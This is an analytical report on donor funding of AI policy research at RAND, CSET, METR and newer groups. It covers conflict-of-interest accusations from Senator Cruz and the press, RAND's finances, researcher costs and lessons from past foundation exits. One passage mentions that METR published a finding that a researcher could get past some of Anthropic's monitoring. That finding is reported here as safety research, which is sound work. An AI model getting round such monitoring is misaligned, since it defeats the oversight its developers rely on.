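Jaan Tallinn also invested in Anthropic, according to *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tallinn gives to RAND. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises him on grants, has supported METR. Bankman-Fried, also named in the title, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

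Matheny had a more direct connection. In September 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed him as one of the trust's five initial trustees. The trust could elect some of Anthropic's directors and was due to elect a majority within four years. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so Matheny did not stand to profit. But he was a trustee on October 30, when Biden signed an executive order, which RAND had helped with, requiring reports from companies developing the largest models.

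Matheny left the trust that December. Anthropic said he wanted to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). VentureBeat reported that his term was due to end on December 31 anyway. It is unclear whether he decided to leave before or after Politico's story.

Open Philanthropy had at least two other ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. So in the fall of 2023, an Anthropic director was probably recommending grants to an institution whose president was an Anthropic trustee. An official reading RAND's advice on how to regulate AI companies would have had good reason to want to know about these ties, though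 they don't show that anyone made a grant to help Anthropic.

Matheny, who helped govern RAND, also sat on the board of Horizon, which places fellows at think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy was funding both organizations.

### Cruz's inquiries

Cruz began in July 2024 by asking the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about staff they had borrowed or hired to carry out Biden's order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) notes that government watchdogs had praised the law that allows such staff loans. But Cruz had a fair point about oversight. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them.

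On September 13 he wrote to Matheny. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, mixes accurate facts, outdated facts, and unsupported accusations.

| Cruz's claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting the order | Partly. RAND confirmed initial recommendations, and Politico reported substantial drafts |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk | Yes, in two gifts |
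| Matheny is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No. He had left nine months earlier |
| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of AI companies | No. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provided most of its money, though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic |
| Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, connects it to OpenAI | Only in the past. She left OpenAI's board in November 2023, after it fired Sam Altman and he returned |
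| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | Yes, according to the page on Horizon's website that Cruz cites |
| RAND supported a government censorship campaign | Not shown. RAND had federal contracts to study misinformation, but Cruz gives no example of RAND getting anyone's speech removed |

The mistake about the trust made Cruz's letter easier to dismiss. If he had checked the dates, he could have made the stronger charge that Matheny was a trustee while the White House was finishing the order.

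Cruz spent much of the letter on work unrelated to AI safety donors. He cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts on misinformation and a RAND paper about tracking false information in virtual worlds. CAST's researchers may never have read that paper. A new AI safety group would have had no unrelated past work for him to cite.

Senator Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in the order and to identify everyone who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked for the names of people whose work at RAND was funded by another organization, presumably including Horizon fellows, and a list of every federal grant or contract on AI or misinformation since Biden took office. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests in all, including one about meetings. Cruz also invited whistleblowers to contact his office.

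No reply from RAND seems to be public. Cruz was then the committee's senior minority member, so he could not issue a subpoena on his own. He became chairman in January 2025 but doesn't appear to have pursued RAND in public. Trump rescinded the order that month. Two months before Cruz wrote his letter, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, so the letter probably had little to do with Trump's decision.

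### The 2026 reports

The Washington Examiner's April 2026 story about Ben Buchanan was better documented than Cruz's letter, because the newspaper had used a freedom of information request to get records of Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House. The allegation of a conflict of interest is an inference from those records, from Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and from Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

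The dates weaken that inference. Open Philanthropy first funded CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so it can't have created the center to help the company. The dates alone less easily rule out that motive for its later grants, because it made two of them in 2021. Anthropic supported the chip export controls that Buchanan worked on, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule.

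Buchanan replied that he had spent his career trying to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI, and that he had followed every ethics rule. For its story about CSET's staff, the Washington Examiner also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny, who had left CSET five years earlier, but it printed none.

In June the New York Post promoted a report by the Bull Moose Project on Coefficient Giving and its allies. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's account deceptive and says the report puts the network's spending at $5.9 billion. That is far more than Coefficient Giving has committed to AI safety, so most of the money probably went to other causes.

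Two more attacks came in September. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn about AI. "Allies" is a vague word, and a group could have such a backer without taking any of the company's money or advice.

Four days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) called METR "Anthropic's favored" outside evaluator. It compared AI safety researchers to the people who had advised social media companies on disinformation, and criticized METR's chief executive for supporting open borders.

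METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees, but this policy still allows some ties to Anthropic, because a donor such as Tallinn can own shares without working there. METR also began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was another of Anthropic's first trustees. But METR has hardly protected Anthropic, since it published its finding that a METR researcher could get past some of the company's monitoring.

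The Foundation for Freedom Online also argued that working with RAND compromised METR, because RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. That figure is correct. In 2023, critics had instead said that private money compromised RAND. A joint project like Canary is open to both complaints.

### What was already public

Much of the information behind these stories was not secret. Cruz's footnotes show that Open Philanthropy's pages on both 2023 gifts were online by June 21, 2024, nearly three months before his letter. The pages may not have been online before Politico's story, although Politico's total for the year was close to the actual figure.

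VentureBeat's reporter had spent much of that year trying to understand effective altruism, but still interviewed two of the authors without realizing who had paid for their report. The reporter later found the connections by searching the web and the Effective Altruism Forum. If someone that familiar with the subject could miss them at first, a busy congressional aide probably would too.

Politico's main news was that RAND had worked on the executive order, which a list of donors would not have revealed. People then had to combine facts from sources such as a grant page, a list of trustees and a Senate hearing. To people seeing those facts together for the first time, they looked like something RAND had tried to hide.

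News that a tie had ended spread slowly. Stein-Perlman, who follows Anthropic's governance closely, learned of Matheny's departure months later and complained that the company had not publicized it better. That September, Cruz still mistakenly treated Matheny's tie to Anthropic as current.

Disclosure helped RAND in one way. Once the donor had published the gifts, nobody could credibly accuse RAND of hiding them, and the debate shifted to what they meant. RAND could benefit more from disclosure by publishing one page on its AI work for government that lists the main donors, the staff involved and their ties to AI companies. RAND's current list of funders, which records Coefficient Giving under another charity's name, is hard to use for this.

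### RAND's income before and after

RAND's fiscal year ends on September 30, so fiscal 2023 ended before Politico's story, and fiscal 2025 was the first full year after Cruz's letter. The federal figures below come from ProcurementExpress' *Audit 310071* (2024), *Audit 352709* (2025) and *Audit 398739* (2026), which summarize RAND's audits. The last two rows come from RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

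| $ millions | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending under federal grants and contracts | 299.8 | 315.4 | 323.0 |
| Of which, staff loans to agencies | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Contracts and grants from all sources | not given | 426.5 | 426.2 |
| Contributions | not given | 32.7 | 96.7 |

Federal spending rose almost 8 percent in two years, a little faster than prices. The staff loans cover every subject RAND studies, so they are only a rough guide to AI work. Still, they cost more in fiscal 2025 than before the controversy, even though Cruz had attacked such loans and a new administration ran the agencies for most of that year.

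Donors don't seem to have been deterred either. Contributions to RAND nearly tripled in fiscal 2025. RAND generally records a multiyear promise in the year the donor makes it, so one or two large promises could explain much of the increase. New grants with donor restrictions fell by about $18 million in the same year, so RAND may also have moved some gifts from one line of its accounts to another.

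However, RAND's federal contracts fell from $282.3 million in Washington Technology's *2024 Top 100* (2024) to $262.9 million in its *2025 Top 100* (2025). Defense contracts stayed at about $171 million, while civilian contracts fell by nearly a fifth. The rankings don't break down the civilian total by agency, so they can't show whether the fall was related to AI.

According to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, RAND reported on its website that it received $62.1 million from the Office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies in fiscal 2022. By fiscal 2025, that revenue had grown by about a third, to $82.1 million. RAND's total revenue grew at almost the same rate.

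Large contracts take years to arrange, so annual revenue might not fall until some time after a loss of trust, and new awards are a better test. In October 2024, less than three weeks after Cruz's letter, the Air Force gave RAND an order worth up to $31.7 million without competition, according to HigherGov. The order was for that year's core research plan, which officials had presumably settled before the letter.

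The July 2026 order for RAND's National Defense Research Institute is stronger evidence, because the Pentagon had plenty of time to reconsider by then. Jamison reports that the $452.5 million order falls under a contract worth up to $985.6 million. The institute's previous contract, due to end in December 2025, was worth $417 million, according to GovCon Wire's *RAND Receives $417M DOD Policy Research Support Contract*. The new contract may run longer, but the Pentagon was plainly not trying to get rid of RAND.

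The audit summaries record no findings about federal awards in any of the three years. But RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* for fiscal 2025 contains a corrective action plan, and RAND restated its 2024 accounts to fix an error, so auditors may have found an accounting problem. Nothing connects this to AI donors. This kind of audit mainly checks whether RAND spent federal money properly and wouldn't detect a donor's influence on research.

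RAND's most likely loss is a grant from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, two people with knowledge of the matter named RAND as one of the groups the agency planned to fund when the House Science Committee objected. RAND's client list for fiscal 2025 includes only one part of the Commerce Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, so the grant was never made, was under $100,000, or ended before that year. Even if the committee did stop the grant, its letter came two days before Politico's story and was mostly about the quality of the research.

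### CSET, Horizon, METR and other groups

CSET now relies more on other donors, but it began looking for them long before the bad publicity, so the publicity is unlikely to be the main reason. There is no public sign that Georgetown has tried to distance itself from the center. The Buchanan story is only eight months old, and CSET's 2026 donor list will be the first to show whether it deterred any donors.

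Horizon was still recruiting fellows in August 2026, nearly three years after Politico first reported on it. But Horizon doesn't publish how many host offices turn its fellows down, so if an office quietly stopped taking them, there would be no public record of it.

It is too early to judge the effect on METR. OpenAI invited METR's researchers in before the September attacks, so the invitation can't show how METR's reputation has held up since. Whether the companies and the British and European AI offices keep working with METR will be a better sign.

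Cruz made a different accusation against the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British policy group. In late 2024, he asked the Justice Department about foreign involvement in American AI policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). FedScoop reports that he wanted documents showing whether the Centre had registered as a foreign agent. People who are required to register and deliberately don't can go to prison, so even a weak accusation may mean hiring lawyers. No charge or formal finding seems to have followed.

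Sen. Cruz later investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a smaller nonprofit than RAND. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* focuses on grants the forum had received from the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. An organization with no federal money gives Congress less to investigate, which is an advantage for METR and Encode that RAND can't have.

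### Does a large institution cope better?

RAND has clearly survived the publicity, and so have the smaller groups. The Center for AI Policy closed because it lost its donors, not because anyone exposed them. These outcomes therefore don't show that a new organization in RAND's place would have failed.

Size probably helps an organization most when it has to answer inquiries. RAND has lawyers, a press office and staff who keep records of its contracts. A group with ten employees could lose weeks of research time answering a letter like Cruz's. RAND's other clients also give officials a reason to keep working with it even if they dislike its AI research.

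Complaints about one donor spread to RAND's president, the White House's AI order and the agencies that borrow outside staff. This partly supports the opposite argument, that exposure does more damage at a place like RAND because it spreads. RAND's own employees were also worried, and revenue figures would not show whether any of them left or avoided AI projects afterward. But there is no good evidence of serious financial damage to RAND or its government partners.

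RAND still has far more to lose than a new group does. Losing only 5 percent of its federal work would cost it about $16 million a year, as much as Open Philanthropy gave it for AI in 2023. A donor might not mind that risk, but RAND's health and education researchers could reasonably object to it.

The tie to Anthropic has also become riskier since 2023. The Pentagon has barred the company from military contracts, and an appeals court upheld the ban in September 2026 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). RAND won its large order two months before the ruling. But the Pentagon's rules forbid outside work that creates even a perceived conflict of interest for an FFRDC, and a hostile official could point out that some of RAND's AI money comes from people who invested in a blacklisted company.

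Matheny has left Anthropic's trust, so an official could no longer use his seat there against RAND. Other think tanks may face the same problem, since Anthropic later appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, to the trust. RAND could reduce its risk by barring its senior leaders from any role at an AI company and by asking its Pentagon sponsors to review large AI gifts before it accepts them. The sponsors might turn some gifts down, but RAND would find that out before it had hired anyone with the money.

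## What a grant costs, what it buys and how long it lasts

A donor with $10 million to spend over three years could pay for 25 researcher-years at $400,000 each, or about 33 at $300,000 each. A researcher-year is one researcher's full-time work for a year, plus a share of the managers, accountants and offices that support it. RAND and the independent groups don't seem to publish a price per researcher-year, so a donor has to estimate it from their accounts and staff numbers.

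### The cost of a researcher

RAND spent $544.4 million in fiscal 2025, or $483.6 million without subcontractors and outside professional services. Its staff numbers are harder to find. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) reports that it laid off 192 people in October 2025. Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce* puts that at more than 11 percent of its staff, which implies about 1,700 employees and, using the lower spending figure, roughly $285,000 per employee. A RAND tax filing on ProPublica lists 2,296 employees, but these filings count everyone who worked there at any point in a calendar year.

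RAND's bid for a state contract gives almost the same figure. The New Hampshire Insurance Department (2025) compared four offers for a study of ambulance costs. RAND's was the most expensive overall, at $400,000, but the cheapest per hour, at $157. The other bidders quoted between $271 and $386 an hour. At RAND's rate, 1,810 hours of work, the Pentagon's definition of a staff year, would cost about $284,000. An expert on AI security would presumably cost more than the average person on an ambulance study.

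The estimates are rougher for newer organizations. CSET had about 60 full-time staff, and its gifts from Open Philanthropy and other donors come to $15 million to $18 million a year if it spent them evenly from 2019 to 2025. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, but its current staff list is from 2026, so its estimate in the table is based on an assumed 20 to 30 employees in 2024.

| Organization | Annual spending ($ millions) | Staff | Cost per employee |
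|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 483.6 | About 1,700 | $285,000 |
| CSET | 15 to 18 | About 60 | $255,000 to $295,000 |
| METR | 8.2 | 20 to 30 (assumed) | $275,000 to $410,000 |

CSET is part of Georgetown, so it is not fully independent, and it had fewer staff in its early years. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that RAND costs much more than a new group. If a third of RAND's employees are not researchers, each researcher costs about $430,000. A new group could reduce that to $300,000 only by paying less or employing very few support staff.

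RAND's overhead is easier to measure. RAND spent $112.8 million on management and fundraising, or 26 cents for every dollar it spent on research. Federal contracts reimburse RAND for overhead at negotiated rates. If a donor refuses to pay a full share of overhead, RAND has to find the money elsewhere.

Evaluators need access to AI models as well as money for salaries and overhead. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of free model access in six days at OpenAI, as much as a researcher might cost for a year. If AI companies started charging for access, METR would need much larger grants to do the same work.

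### The break-even example

Besides the cost of a researcher-year (c), a donor needs to know the share of the work that is on the donor's question (a) and the chance that this work reaches a decision-maker (p). The donor's return per dollar is a × p ÷ c, and RAND is the better choice if this number is higher there than at an independent organization.

Suppose that c is $400,000 and a is 0.6 at RAND, while at a new group c is $300,000 and a is 0.95. The donor's $10 million buys 25 researcher-years at RAND, of which 15 are on the donor's question. At the new group it buys about 33, of which almost 32 are on the question. To make up for that, p has to be about 2.1 times as high at RAND:

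(0.95 ÷ 300,000) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 400,000) ≈ 2.1

If one in five pieces of work at the new group reached a decision-maker, RAND would need slightly more than two in five of its own to do so to match the group. If the new group's rate were above 47 percent, RAND could not match the group even if officials used everything RAND produced.

The values in this example are illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

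| Change to the example | How many times higher p must be at RAND |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| The gift is for AI safety only, so a is 0.9 at RAND | 1.4 |
| A researcher-year costs $400,000 at both | 1.6 |
| Both of these changes | 1.1 |
| The new group pays salaries close to AI companies', so c is $500,000 there | 1.3 |
| RAND's president spends most of the gift on other subjects, so a is 0.3 | 4.2 |
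| The new group takes a year to hire its staff | 1.8 |

The last row assumes that the new group hires at a steady pace through its first year, and so has half its staff on average that year. Over the three years, it loses about five and a half researcher-years but saves $1.7 million, enough to run for another six months. RAND would also need time to recruit AI specialists, though it could start with people it already employs.

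The donor has the most control over *a* at RAND. Restricting the gift to AI safety lowers the required advantage from 2.1 to 1.4, though the donor may lose some goodwill from RAND's president. The cost estimates above suggest that $300,000 is too low for many new groups. If the gift is restricted and a new group costs as much as the RAND grant, RAND needs only a slightly better chance than the new group of reaching decision-makers.

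Nobody has measured p for either route. RAND's help with the 2023 executive order came sooner after its grant than any result IAPS has claimed, but one quick success doesn't show that a typical RAND report is twice as likely to reach an official. The comparison is clearer for classified work. A group without clearances has almost no chance of contributing to the NSA's tests, so RAND is the better choice for that work at nearly any price.

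### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, a report counts as a success once it reaches a decision-maker, even if that person distrusts it or acts on bad advice in it. All successes also count equally. A donor hoping for one result as important as the Nunn-Lugar Act should care more about which institution could produce an exceptional report than about the average report.

Exposure adds a cost that falls mostly on other people. If a $10 million gift created a 5 percent chance that RAND would lose $16 million of federal work, the expected loss would be $800,000. Adding that to the gift would raise the cost of a researcher-year at RAND from $400,000 to $432,000, so p would have to be 2.3 times as high there. The 5 percent is a guess and may be too high, judging by RAND's federal income after 2023.

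The formula also does not account for whether the work would have happened without the gift. Open Philanthropy knew that without RAND, Vermont would have got a marijuana report from a cheaper researcher. If half of the AI work a donor funded at RAND would have happened anyway, the required advantage would double to 4.2.

New groups can have the same problem. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that Redwood Research's work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." The work probably depends on philanthropy as a whole, but not on every donor. METR has several large funders, so another $10 million might partly replace money that one of them would have given.

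### When the grant ends at RAND

RAND could afford to keep a small AI program going for a while. At the end of fiscal 2025, it held $18.6 million that donors had restricted to Global and Emerging Risks, the division that contains CAST, up from $8.6 million a year earlier. That would pay for about 46 researcher-years at $400,000 each, though some of the money may be for subjects other than AI. RAND's board also controlled $209.8 million in investments, from which RAND drew $10.7 million that year for all purposes.

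But RAND has no obligation to use its own money this way, and it has had to make cuts. In fiscal 2025 its research spending rose 19 percent while its income from contracts and grants hardly changed, and it began layoffs three weeks after the fiscal year ended. A spokesman said RAND was "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago." Those laid off at its Santa Monica headquarters included seven policy analysts and five policy researchers. There is no public information on whether CAST lost anyone, but a job at a large institution is evidently not much safer than one at a well-funded small group.

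Other clients could take over funding for some of the work. The Pentagon's AI office and the NSA already hire RAND, as do foundations interested in international security, such as the Carnegie Corporation. But 92 percent of RAND's American contract and grant revenue comes from federal agencies, which would mostly pay for research on questions they choose themselves. CAST could probably find another funder for its research on AI security, but it might not find one for its research on mirror life, which doesn't exist yet.

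RAND's gifts are also less diverse than its long list of funders suggests. At the end of fiscal 2025, one donor accounted for roughly $35 million, or about 68 percent, of the money that donors had promised RAND but not yet paid. RAND does not name the donor in its accounts.

A donor who wants the work to last could fund an endowment instead. RAND already has a $3 million endowed chair in China policy. RAND spends about 5 percent of its board-controlled investments a year, and at that rate a $10 million endowment would provide $500,000 a year, enough for one researcher and a part-time assistant. The endowment would take 20 years to pay for the 25 researcher-years that $10 million would buy if spent right away. Donors who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a decade will probably not want to wait that long.

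### When the leader leaves

The main long-term risk to RAND's AI work is that its president, Jason Matheny, could leave, because he had discretion over most of Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND. He was still president in April 2026, when RAND (2026) announced three new trustees. A successor might prefer to spend discretionary money on health or education, and would be free to do so.

In January, RAND made Jim Mitre, who knows the AI work well, its chief research officer (RAND, 2026). He had run Global and Emerging Risks and now leads research across the whole institution. If Matheny left, the AI centers would probably still have a senior ally, at least at first. That doesn't guarantee them money, since Mitre is also responsible for every other program.

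The most relevant precedent is CSET, which kept Open Philanthropy's support after Matheny left and already had his successor, Dewey Murdick, on its founding team. A donor to RAND could ask for something similar, such as a named deputy for the AI program and a promise to consult the donor if RAND's president changes.

Small groups depend on their leaders even more. Many of Encode's relationships with legislators, for example, presumably belong to its founder, Sneha Revanur. A new group can prepare for its leader's departure by helping its deputy director build relationships with donors and officials. This costs little money, but a founder working 70 hours a week may never find time for it.

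### Reserves and the second donor

A new group that loses its main donor has nobody else to pay its staff, so it needs savings. METR's income in 2024 exceeded its spending by $5.4 million, which would cover about eight months of spending at that year's rate. The Center for AI Policy had only 30 days of funding left when it appealed for money, which was too little time for most foundations to consider an application.

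A group spending $3.3 million a year needs about $1.7 million for a six-month reserve. A donor with $10 million could set that aside at the start and still pay for almost 28 researcher-years at $300,000 each. If the group found new funding, it could keep the reserve or spend it on more research. If it didn't, staff would have time to finish their reports and find other jobs.

A second donor is harder to find because other funders may assume the first will keep paying. One solution is for the first donor to give part of the money only if someone else matches it. A good group could miss its target and lose money it needs, so the matching portion should be small in the first year.

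### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

The Hewlett Foundation spent $163.6 million over ten years building up research on cybersecurity policy, a field that also needed people who understood both technology and government. It launched the initiative in 2014, renewed it in 2017 and, as it had long planned, left at the end of 2023. The foundation commissioned Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which drew on internal documents, surveys, and interviews with grantees, experts and other funders.

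Most of Hewlett's early cybersecurity money went to universities. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley each got $15 million. Together, those grants made up about two-thirds of the $67 million that Hewlett had awarded by the end of 2017, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. Think tanks, including RAND, shared just over $2.2 million in 2014.

In 2017 Hewlett decided to fund fewer think tanks, with larger, longer and more flexible grants. The evaluation names four of these "anchor" think tanks: the Carnegie Endowment, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute and CSET. RAND is not among them. CSET opened only in 2019, so Hewlett was willing to make a long-term commitment to a center with almost no record.

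The evaluators found that Hewlett's money had helped create new cyber policy groups at think tanks, whose researchers went on to testify to Congress and take government jobs. But the evaluators could not tell whether the think tanks had enough funding to last after Hewlett left. They were more confident about the university programs, because student enrollment had grown and many interviewees expected the programs to continue.

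Universities have advantages that think tanks lack, including tuition and permanent teaching posts. RAND shares these advantages to a small degree through its graduate school, which has a permanent endowment of $38.4 million. Matheny's decision to put some of Open Philanthropy's money into the school could therefore have a longer-lasting effect than his other choices, though it took money from AI research in the short run.

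Hewlett may also have made it harder for its grantees to replace its money. Some interviewees thought that its large early grants had discouraged other funders, who saw no need to join in. They suggested that Hewlett should have approached those funders as partners from the start. Coefficient Giving could have the same effect on AI safety if it pays nearly all of a new group's costs.

The evaluation is limited because many of the people interviewed had received Hewlett's money and had reason to be grateful. It also came out before Hewlett left, so its comments on survival are predictions. CSET, at least, was still operating and attracting new donors two years later. The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* concludes that the foundation's grants both created interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that was already growing.

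### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field more abruptly. It had given just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020 under a strategy whose goals included an international agreement on the materials used in nuclear weapons. After a review in late 2020, it decided to stop earlier than planned. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that MacArthur "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available.

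The MacArthur Foundation then spent roughly $30 million on a final three-year program. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews over 20 months, about half with grantees and half with outside experts and funders. It rates four groups of grants on a scale from "no progress" through "some" and "mixed" to "good."

| Purpose of the grants | $ millions | Grantees | Progress |
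|---|---|---|---|
| Support established "anchor" organizations | 12.8 | 10 | Good |
| Bring in new people and organizations | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge prevailing ideas about nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | Some |

These ratings aren't a like-for-like comparison, though they seem to favor established organizations. The average anchor got about $1.3 million, three times as much as the average grantee in the program for new people and organizations. The anchors also had easier goals: they were supposed to look for replacement funding and stay on good terms with MacArthur, while grantees in the other program were supposed to change who had influence in the field.

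The anchors had larger grants, and nearly half found some replacement funding, but most still worried about carrying on as before. Grantees said that MacArthur had been fundamental to the existence of many of them. So even a well-known, decades-old organization can be unable to replace one donor. Unlike these grantees, RAND has hundreds of other clients, but its AI centers may be just as dependent on one donor.

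A few grantees noticed that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. An AI safety donor who pays for training should therefore think about who will employ the trainees three years later.

MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a program from the start and be clear with grantees about it. MacArthur spent almost a quarter of its total spending on the program on ending it. The same share of a $10 million grant would be $2.3 million, somewhat more than the six-month reserve suggested above.

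### Forty billion dollars a year

AI safety donors may soon have more trouble spending money than finding it. Berger's forecast of about $40 billion a year assumes that the new donors will spend 10 percent of their assets annually once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. It uses Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). Ransohoff values the OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI at about $220 billion, so one institution may control more than half of the money.

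The assumption about spending is the weakest part. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says very wealthy people normally give away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce only $4.4 billion a year. Even $40 billion would be a modest addition to total American giving, which reached a record $617 billion in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*).

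If 1 percent of the new money went to research on AI safety and policy, that would be $44 million a year on Allardice's figure, enough for about 110 researchers at $400,000 each. RAND and the existing independent groups could probably hire that many within a few years. On Berger's figure, it would be $400 million a year, enough for about 1,000 researchers, which is many more than CAST, METR, IAPS and Redwood could manage without changing completely.

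RAND could take some of the larger sum. But another $100 million a year in gifts would raise donations and foundation money from 19 percent of its revenue to about a third. Pentagon sponsors have the right to object if outside money appears to create a conflict of interest, and critics in Congress would have a much stronger case than Cruz did. RAND would also have to hire about 250 researchers in a field where experienced people are scarce.

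Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), in *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, argue that the new donors should fund existing organizations. Both help run one, the nonprofit JVS Bay Area, so they have a stake in that advice. For AI safety, existing organizations could include universities as well as RAND. Hewlett gave three universities $15 million each, and evaluators thought their programs were the part of its work most likely to last. But a university center can be slow to set up, and its researchers may prefer writing academic papers to answering officials' questions quickly.

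New organizations have no fixed limit on the total funding they can use, because donors can keep founding more of them. At $300,000 per researcher-year, $100 million a year would pay for about 330 researchers, or roughly ten groups of METR's current size. Judging by the applications for IAPS's fellowship, many people want such jobs. Probably far fewer could run one of the groups, and a bad director can waste several years of other people's work.

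The shortage of directors is a reason to start with small grants. A donor could give ten new groups $1 million each for the first year, then put most of the later funding into the three or four that had hired well and produced something officials used. The others could close with enough notice for their researchers to move to a surviving group or to RAND.
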